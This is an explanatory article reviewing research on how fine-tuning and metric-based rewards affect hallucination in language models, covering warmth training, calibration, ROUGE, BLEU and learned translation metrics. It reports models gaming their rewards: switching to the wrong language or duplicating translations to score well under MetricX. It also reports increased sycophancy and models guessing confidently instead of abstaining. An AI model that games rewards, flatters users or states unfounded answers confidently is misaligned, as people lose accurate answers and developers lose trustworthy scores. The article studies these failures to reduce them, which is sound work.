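# Hallucination caused by fine-tuning: how optimising a language model for one task raises confident errors in others

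## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a narrower set of examples or rewards, usually to make it better at one task. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or that the model's source or tools don't support. Many researchers think that optimising a model hard for one task (the target task) makes it confidently state more falsehoods about subjects unrelated to the training (off-target domains).

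Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) describe such a case in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five language models, from the small Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The training data were real conversations between people and chatbots, with the chatbot's replies rewritten in a friendlier style but with the same content. There were only 1,617 conversations, according to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The models became warmer, with a standard measure of warmth rising sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelling off. They also got more facts wrong. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase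 was 7.43 points after adjustment for model and task. Llama-8b also lost 8.6 points on a standard test of general knowledge, but scores on that test and a standard test of school mathematics otherwise hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have noticed little.

The cause of this is disputed, and the dispute depends on a point of experimental design. Understanding it requires knowing how developers train these models, what researchers count as a hallucination, and what "too much" fine-tuning might mean.

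### The stages of training

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. During pre-training, it does this over an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that the training objective favours the most probable token and does not explicitly penalise factual errors.

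A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. SFT uses the same learning rule as pre-training and changes only the data. It therefore makes each example answer more probable, whether or not the model had any prior basis for it.

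In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from a second model (the reward model), which is trained on human annotators' comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. They may also come from a program that compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests.

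Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters set during pre-training, so it can also change outputs outside the target task, an effect called spillover. Ibrahim and colleagues trained most of their models with LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA can still cause spillover because the model uses the added matrices for every input.

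### Five things called hallucination

The word "hallucination" has no settled use. Maleki and colleagues (2024), whose review is cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), searched fourteen bibliographic databases for a settled use and found none. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies factual questions might call it correct. Studies of fine-tuning count at least five different things as hallucinations.

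One meaning of hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the same model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the word only in this sense in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and they treat the loss of the correct answer as factual forgetting. This definition suits the claim well because it excludes errors the model already made before fine-tuning.

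Another kind of confident error is answering a question that has no answer. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of a model that supplies a population figure for Atlantis. The model should decline to answer such questions, so the natural measure is how often it does.

Researchers also count unsupported claims as hallucinations, even when the model was given no source document. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model naming a Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars. To find such claims, evaluators typically break a long answer into single statements and look each one up.

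The oldest use of "hallucination" refers to summaries and translations that are unfaithful to their source. Liu and colleagues trace it to work on machine translation from 2019. In their example, a model summarises a news article about a company missing analysts' revenue forecasts, but writes that the company beat them. This is an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that cannot be confirmed from the source. The addition may be true, so a summary can be factually accurate and still count as hallucinated.

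Finally, a model can invent tool calls. Many models now work as agents, which means they act through outside programs such as search engines and databases. An agent can call a tool that does not exist, or report the result of a search it never ran. These errors concern what the model did or reported doing, so looking up facts will not necessarily expose them.

There is no reason to expect these five to rise and fall together. Training a model to stick closely to a document might well improve its summaries without improving its recall of facts. This is why Liu and colleagues complain that a claim to have reduced "hallucinations by 40%" means little by itself.

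Researchers also disagree about whether a hallucination must be stated confidently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for errors stated without any sign of doubt, arguing that readers of a hedged error are at least warned. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own paper had done so.

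Kim and colleagues also propose a test that is relevant to fine-tuning, in which a question the model got wrong is asked again in about ten other wordings. If the model answers any of them correctly, the knowledge was still accessible, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the model has lost the fact.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence can also be a number, such as the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. The condition is P(*Y* = 1 | *f(X)* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that occurs, in the notation of *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), where *Y* = 1 means that the answer is correct and *f(X)* is the confidence.

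The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural networks. One sorts the answers into *M* bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

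Here *n* is the number of answers and |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct. It gives five with confidence 0.9, three with 0.7 and two with 0.5. With five bins of width 0.2, two of which are empty, the sum is calculated as follows.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
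| 0.8–1.0 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.16. Suppose fine-tuning raises the model's score to seven correct answers out of ten but also raises its confidence to 0.9 on all of them. Accuracy has improved, but the ECE has worsened to 0.20. If confidence had instead dropped to 0.5 on every answer, the ECE would also be 0.20, but the model would be underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A low ECE also does not guarantee useful answers. A model that gets six answers out of ten right and assigns 0.6 confidence to each has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not indicate which four are wrong.

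The invented case resembles what happens in practice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have fine-tuned to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to developers tracking accuracy but not calibration, and to most benchmarks giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Calibration can also suffer without fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answer immediately, but poorly calibrated when they reason step by step first.

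### Four meanings of "over-aggressive"

People who warn against over-aggressive fine-tuning may have any of four things in mind.

The claim may be about too many training steps. The worry is that the model overfits, meaning it keeps fitting the quirks of its examples after it has learned whatever was useful in them. Kaplan and colleagues have evidence that long training does not necessarily harm factual recall. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, to answer short factual questions, using only facts it already knew. Its accuracy on other known facts held steady throughout training and ended at 96%.

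The claim may be about optimising too hard for a proxy metric, a computable score that stands in for the quality people want. Common scores for summaries and translations, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Alansari and Luqman note that such metrics often miss factual errors. On this reading, the problem is the gap between the score and the truth, and harder optimisation exposes more of that gap.

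People who make this claim may mean that the training data are too narrow in subject or form, so the model's behaviour drifts on everything the data leave out. Or they may mean that the data are full of facts the model does not know. When Kaplan and colleagues made half of the training questions about such facts, accuracy on held-out facts fell to 78%.

Each cause has a different remedy: stopping training earlier for excess steps, a better score for a bad proxy, a broader mixture for narrow data, and filtering or a different training method for unfamiliar facts. A study that changes two of these causes at once cannot show which one caused the errors.

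Recent surveys tend to conflate them and to present the claim as settled. Alansari and Luqman list "overfitting on task-specific data" as a cause of hallucination and say that narrow, domain-specific fine-tuning raises the risk on unfamiliar prompts. They cite another survey for the overfitting and Gekhman and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, for the effect of narrow domains. But that experiment varied how many unknown facts the training data contained, not how narrow the domain was. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports the result more exactly, saying that models learn examples with new knowledge slowly and, having learned them, may make more errors about what they knew before.

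The survey by Lamba and colleagues offers weaker evidence for the claim. It says that fine-tuning on small data sets without sufficient attention to facts can produce confident errors, and it cites two papers. One presents Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that fine-tuning made better at medical questions. The other, *Alignment for Honesty*, uses fine-tuning to teach models to admit ignorance. The survey's concrete example is a LLaMA model that invented legal sources after fine-tuning on small legal collections. For this it cites *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which contains no LLaMA model or legal text and dates from a month before Meta released LLaMA. That paper corrects individual mistakes in two much smaller models, BERT and BART, on fact-checking and question-answering tasks. One of its results is somewhat relevant. When Huang and colleagues corrected BERT's mistakes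 one after another by fine-tuning its last layer, the model kept about 89% of its accuracy on its original training data and only 59% of the earlier corrections. This shows that fine-tuning for one correction can undo others, but it doesn't support the survey's example of invented legal sources.

None of this makes the claim false. It does mean that the support has to come from experiments.

### What a convincing test needs

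A convincing experiment tests one model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It shows that the target score rose, because otherwise the training may simply have broken the model. It also measures performance on tasks other than the target and counts wrong answers separately from abstentions, because either can lower accuracy. Finally, it includes a control, a second training run that matches the first in everything except the suspected cause.

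The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The share of its answers that a judge preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The loss is about 2.6 points when measured from the starting model, and 7.4 points when measured from the highest accuracy reached during any of their training runs. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one would be more relevant to most users of the model.

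The warmth study meets most of this standard. It compares models before and after fine-tuning and reports both a rising target score and off-target errors, but it counts wrong answers and does not measure calibration. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Because cold training did little harm, they concluded that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, was the likely cause.

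Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, chose a different control and reached a different conclusion. They rebuilt the training set at a larger size, 15,870 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites and another on the original replies, with no change of tone. The original replies did damage too. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were these:

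| Model | Trivia, original replies | Trivia, warm replies | Misconceptions, original replies | Misconceptions, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −6 | −9 | −9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | −9 | −9 | −6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −14 | −5 | −3 | −2 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests. They report that training on a smaller set of 4,803 examples, closer to the tests, did much less harm, even with warm replies. But they drew those examples largely from the training portions of the test collections, so many of the tests no longer measured performance on tasks outside the training. Their main control is also not perfectly neutral, because ChatGPT wrote the original replies, and some of them may have contained facts that the smaller models did not know.

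The two controls may not really conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-4o and on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, whereas at least two of the three models in the reply have 8 billion, and smaller models may become less accurate after almost any mismatched fine-tuning. Tone also seems to matter. In the table, training on warm replies lowered trivia scores more than training on the originals did for two of the three models. And when Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, its score on the trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%, which a mismatch in training data cannot explain.

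## Training for BLEU, ROUGE and learned translation scores

Translation and summarisation were among the first tasks for which researchers trained text-generating models directly on a proxy metric. Some of this training made the text unreadable or useless and some reduced hallucination, depending largely on what the metric measured.

### What BLEU and ROUGE count

ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share and ROUGE-2 the pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the count by the length of the output gives the precision *P*, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall *R*. The usual score combines the two:

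$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "The firm sacked 200 workers in Leeds". An output that changes 200 to 300 is false, but it shares six of its seven words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 6/7 and ROUGE-1 is 0.86. The sentence "200 Leeds staff lost their jobs" is true, but only "200" and "Leeds" match, so precision is 2/6, recall is 2/7 and ROUGE-1 is about 0.31.

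BLEU, the older standard for translation, multiplies precisions for sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here *pₙ* is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, because a single sentence without a matching four-word sequence scores zero. For the two sentences about Leeds, a version that uses only single words and word pairs is more informative.

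| Output | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU, up to word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm sacked 300 workers in Leeds | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 200 Leeds staff lost their jobs | Yes | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

A wrong number costs one word, the same as a harmless synonym. Neither score uses the source text at all, so a false detail in the reference counts in favour of any output that repeats it. (Papers usually multiply both scores by 100, as the figures below do.)

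### False summaries with good scores

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often summaries hallucinate. It used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the journalist's opening sentence serves as the reference summary. Trained annotators read 500 articles, each with summaries from four models and the journalist's own, and marked every passage in the summaries that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that was not in the article, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false.

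One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary named "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as the new mayor, getting the party, the first name and the event wrong. The summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above that model's average of 30.0.

ROUGE has some use for comparing whole systems, since the model with the highest average ROUGE in the study was also the one annotators judged most faithful. It is much weaker for single summaries, and Maynez and colleagues found that a test of whether the article implies the summary tracked faithfulness better. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE and BLEU with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. Both had a correlation of about 0.3 with the ratings, and more than half of the summaries that scored well on the metrics were not good according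 to the human ratings. Reinforcement learning scores one output at a time, so training on ROUGE relies on the less reliable single-summary scores.

The XSum models, however, had been trained to reproduce the references rather than to maximise ROUGE, and the references are a likely cause of the hallucinations. The journalist's opening sentence, used as the reference, often contains details that the rest of the article lacks. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), human raters checked 100 articles and judged only 23.6% of the references to be fully supported. A model that imitates such sentences learns to add details it cannot get from the article. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) found that two models trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. Models trained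 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the summaries stay close to the wording of the article, were significantly more faithful.

### ROUGE as a reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model directly on ROUGE. For each article, the model produced one summary by random sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step. The algorithm made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE score, and less probable otherwise. On CNN/Daily Mail, this raised ROUGE-1 from 38.3 to 41.2 and ROUGE-L from 35.5 to 39.1, but human readers found these summaries the least readable. Training on a mixture of ROUGE and ordinary word prediction gave a smaller gain, to 39.9 on ROUGE-1, and restored readability. Scialom and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, suggest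 that a model trained on ROUGE alone loses some of what it learned about language from word prediction.

Training with a ROUGE reward does not have to make summaries less readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) used a ROUGE reward, and raters found its summaries more readable and more relevant than those of a well-known supervised model. Reinforcement learning only chose which sentences to keep. A separate model, trained by imitation, rewrote them, so the reward could not damage the grammar.

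The effect of a ROUGE reward on the truth of a summary is less clear. Böhm and colleagues retrained Chen and Bansal's sentence selector with a reward learned from human ratings and compared it with a ROUGE-trained version on 20 articles. Three raters gave a single mark that covered faithfulness, grammar, conciseness and coverage. The learned reward produced the better summary for 75% of the articles and ROUGE-L for 15%, although the ROUGE-trained version had higher ROUGE scores. But the ROUGE-trained version also repeated itself more often, and a single mark cannot show how much of the difference came from false statements.

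One experiment suggests that training for ROUGE can instead reduce hallucination. In *Reinforcement Replaces Supervision*, Nath, Bhattacharyya and Khadilkar (2023) trained BART, a mid-sized language model, to answer questions from a given document, using a ROUGE-L reward and a little word prediction. On 250 hand-prepared test questions, this model scored 39.1 on ROUGE-L, against 26.4 for the supervised model. Two raters checked 50 answers from each model and judged 26% and 28% of the supervised model's answers correct, against 38% and 32% of the ROUGE-trained model's. Nath and colleagues also report that the supervised model hallucinated more, but they give examples rather than a count. When they swapped the document for a random one, the ROUGE-trained model's score fell by 17 points and the supervised model's by only 5, which suggests that the supervised model had made little use of the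 document.

These gains may be partly due to longer answers, which have more chances to include the right information. The ROUGE-trained answers averaged 234 words, compared with 96 for the supervised answers and 116 for the human ones. Adding a measure of sentence similarity to the reward lowered the share of correct answers to 24% and 18%. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that training on ROUGE must increase hallucination.

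### A BLEU reward that reduced hallucination

The best evidence on BLEU comes from translating text outside the training domain. A translation model trained on one kind of text often produces fluent sentences unrelated to the source when given another kind. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that exposure bias was part of the cause.

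Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. In ordinary training, the model predicts each word of a translation from the source sentence and the correct previous words, but in use the previous words are its own and may be wrong. Because the previous words are always correct in training, the model can learn to rely too much on them and too little on the source. An unfamiliar source sentence makes a wrong first word more likely, and the model then continues with whatever usually followed that word in training.

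For example, one of Wang and Sennrich's models, trained on medical texts, translated a German sentence from the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines." The German sentence tells the listener not to heed those who deny the truth, so the opening "Do not" was right, but the rest looks like text from a medicine leaflet.

Their remedy was minimum risk training, a form of fine-tuning that scores whole translations. It minimises the expected loss

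$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde y} P(\tilde y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

where *x* is a source sentence, *y* its reference translation, *ỹ* a translation sampled from the model and *θ* the model's parameters. The loss Δ was 1 minus a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences. For each source sentence, Wang and Sennrich sampled four translations, and the algorithm shifted probability towards those with the higher BLEU. The model therefore learned from its own outputs, mistakes included.

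Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on law, IT, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged 500 out-of-domain translations per model. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. They ran the comparison with and without label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a model from becoming too certain during training.

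| Model | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, other domains | BLEU, medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| Same, then minimum risk training | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Ordinary training with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| Same, then minimum risk training | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

On medical text, the two models with ordinary training hallucinated in only 1–2% of translations. A second experiment trained models to translate German into Romansh using 100,000 sentence pairs of legal text, then tested them on blogs. Minimum risk training raised BLEU on the blogs by 0.7 points with label smoothing and by 0.1 without it.

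For each out-of-domain source sentence, Wang and Sennrich also compared the probability the model gave to each word of the correct translation with the probability it gave to the words of a random medical sentence of the same length. After ordinary training, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. Later in the sentence the two were about equally probable, so the probabilities did not favour a return to the correct translation once the model had started wrongly. Minimum risk training increased the correct translation's advantage at the later words.

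The same pattern explains why considering more candidate translations can increase hallucination. Translation programs usually keep several partial translations as they work and output the one with the highest total probability. A hallucination that is still among them after the first few words can end up more probable than the correct translation. Increasing the number of candidates from one to fifty raised the hallucination rate from 27% to 39% with label smoothing, and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

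Fine-tuning a model on BLEU scores for medical text reduced hallucination on law, IT, scripture and subtitles. This is evidence against the simple form of the claim that optimising for a proxy metric makes a model hallucinate more elsewhere. The effect probably depends on the kind of error. A changed number barely lowers a BLEU score, but a sentence about driving scores close to zero against a reference about people who deny the truth, because the two share almost no words. The experiment introduced the BLEU objective and training on the model's own outputs together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

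Minimum risk training also barely changed BLEU on medical text, the score it was meant to raise, so harder optimisation might have had a different effect. The gap between hallucination rates of 1–2% and about a third existed before this training began. Ordinary training on narrow data seems a more likely cause of that gap, although these models learned translation from scratch and had no earlier skill in the other domains to lose.

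### Learned metrics as rewards

Word-overlap scores made poor rewards partly because a model could raise them with disfluent text. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that researchers turned to metrics that compare meaning, and that such exploitation fell considerably. The best known of these metrics in translation is COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Its successor, xCOMET, also marks errors and grades their severity. Some metrics, including xCOMET and Google's MetricX, can score a translation against the source sentence alone, which makes them attractive for languages with few human translations.

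A learned metric makes errors, and a model can learn to exploit them during training, as it can with the reward models used for chatbots. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, fine-tuned LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that translates about 100 languages, with MetricX as the only reward. The algorithm compared the scores of eight of the model's translations for each source sentence. The training data contained no reference translations.

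The model learned to translate into the wrong language because MetricX cannot check which language the user requested. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. On MetricX's scale, which runs from −25 to a perfect 0, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. The highest-scoring of the four faulty outputs, at −2.05, was in Chinese but contained an extrinsic hallucination, an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exploited the metric by writing every translation twice. The metric treated the second copy as a human reference that agreed perfectly with the first. The 8-billion-parameter models did not do this.

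Liu, Ouyang and colleagues then repaired the reward in two steps. They gave the lowest possible score to any output in the wrong language, and they added a word-alignment score, which drops when the translation adds words with no counterpart in the source or omits source words. The table gives results for translation from many languages into English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. The first two columns of figures measure overall translation quality. The spBLEU score is BLEU computed on word fragments, and the xCOMET score includes a penalty for output in the wrong language.

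| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens (reference: 62) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The third row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on learned metrics, because a developer who trained on one and tested on another would have seen an improvement. After the language check, the obvious failure was gone and xCOMET had risen above its starting value, but spBLEU had fallen five points below its own. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to over-translation, the addition of unnecessary content, although the untrained model's outputs were slightly longer than the trained model's.

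Translations improved when the model was trained with the full reward. Human judges preferred the trained model's version in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani into Portuguese and 51% from English into Kannada, and rated 34% and 39%, respectively, as ties. The gains extended to target languages that were not in the training data. The faulty reward damaged translation itself, which was the target task, so this part of the study shows a gap between score and quality but provides little evidence about spillover to other tasks. Nobody counted false statements separately from other faults.

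Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, got much better results with a learned reward. They used xCOMET to mark the errors in each translation and gave every word a reward according to how serious the error was. They trained three models this way, including Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model that they had already fine-tuned on human translations. Tower's scores on English-to-German test sentences from 2024 rose on all six metrics. BLEU rose from 45.1 to 46.9, xCOMET, the reward, rose from 88.9 to 91.9, and CometKiwi, which uses no reference translation, rose by 3.9 points.

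Several of the six metrics are closely related to xCOMET, so human ratings are stronger evidence. Two professional translators scored 200 translations by NLLB, another of the models, on a 100-point scale. The average score rose from 64.5 to 66.9 for one translator and from 54.2 to 56.1 for the other. However, chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, fell by about seven points for NLLB's translations between English and French. This is odd because BLEU rose on the same translations. Using plain BLEU as the reward also did no harm, and brought small gains on most metrics.

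Two differences between the studies could explain their results. Ramos and colleagues trained on sentences with human translations and gave the reward function access to them, which makes it much harder for output in the wrong language to score well. They also worked only with English, German and French, for which metric developers have plenty of human ratings. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues had neither advantage. A learned metric seems safest as a reward where human translations and ratings are already plentiful, which is also where people need it least.

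### Rewarding faithfulness directly

ROUGE doesn't check a summary against its source, and one remedy is a reward that does. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true given the text, and researchers have long trained classifiers to recognise entailment. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, combined such a classifier with ROUGE, and raters preferred the resulting summaries to a supervised model's for relevance and readability. But the classifier compared each summary with the reference summary instead of the source, so a detail in the reference that the source didn't support could still earn a reward.

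Roit and colleagues checked it against the article. Their reward for a finished summary was the logarithm of the probability that the article entails it, according to a classifier with 11 billion parameters. A second term penalised the model for drifting away from the supervised model it started as:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{entailment}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{closeness}}$$

A larger α keeps the model closer to its starting point. They fine-tuned T5-XXL, which also has 11 billion parameters, on XSum with α at 0.1 and at 0.2, and sampled less randomly when α was 0.2. Raters then judged summaries of 100 articles.

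| Model | Supported, by the classifier | Supported, by raters | Captures the important information, by raters | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The share of summaries that people found fully supported doubled. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8 over the same training, so a developer watching only ROUGE would have rejected the more faithful model. The improvement also carried over from Reddit posts to CNN/Daily Mail articles. When a model trained with this reward on Reddit posts summarised the articles, the classifier labelled 95.0% of its summaries as supported, compared with 92.5% for its supervised counterpart.

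The classifier was far more lenient than the raters, and the reward could not correct errors that the classifier missed. Of 39 summaries from the most faithful model that the raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title. One correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, but the article never mentioned that he held the post. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepts such details because it learned them in its own training.

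A model can also satisfy an entailment reward by saying less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. One summary initially reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, but later mentioned only the arrests. The raters judged the shorter summaries better at capturing what was important, but these were single sentences about news stories, where there is little to leave out. The same method shortened the summaries from a 220-million-parameter version of T5 much more, to half the length of the references, while the classifier's scores rose as they had for the large model.

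## Rewarding correct answers: fewer refusals and more invented tools

An entailment reward can lead a model to say less, but a reward for correct answers usually has the opposite effect because it gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers now use such rewards widely on mathematics and programming problems, especially to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. This training makes models better at these problems, but it may also teach them to answer every question, including unanswerable questions on other subjects.

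### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students sitting an exam. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under this scoring, even a date picked at random has a higher expected score than abstaining, because it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

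A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 30% confident can expect 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from a guess, so it does better to abstain. Without a penalty, the same guess is worth 0.3 points.

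| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Most benchmarks for language models do not penalise errors, unlike some exams for people, such as older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with invented details. A developer who releases the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to release one that guesses.

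A pre-trained model still has to guess at many facts. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so it cannot work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated pre-trained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. Fine-tuning could remove these errors by teaching the model to decline, but the model would then no longer be calibrated in the sense the proof uses. In practice, reinforcement learning may damage calibration without removing the errors. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

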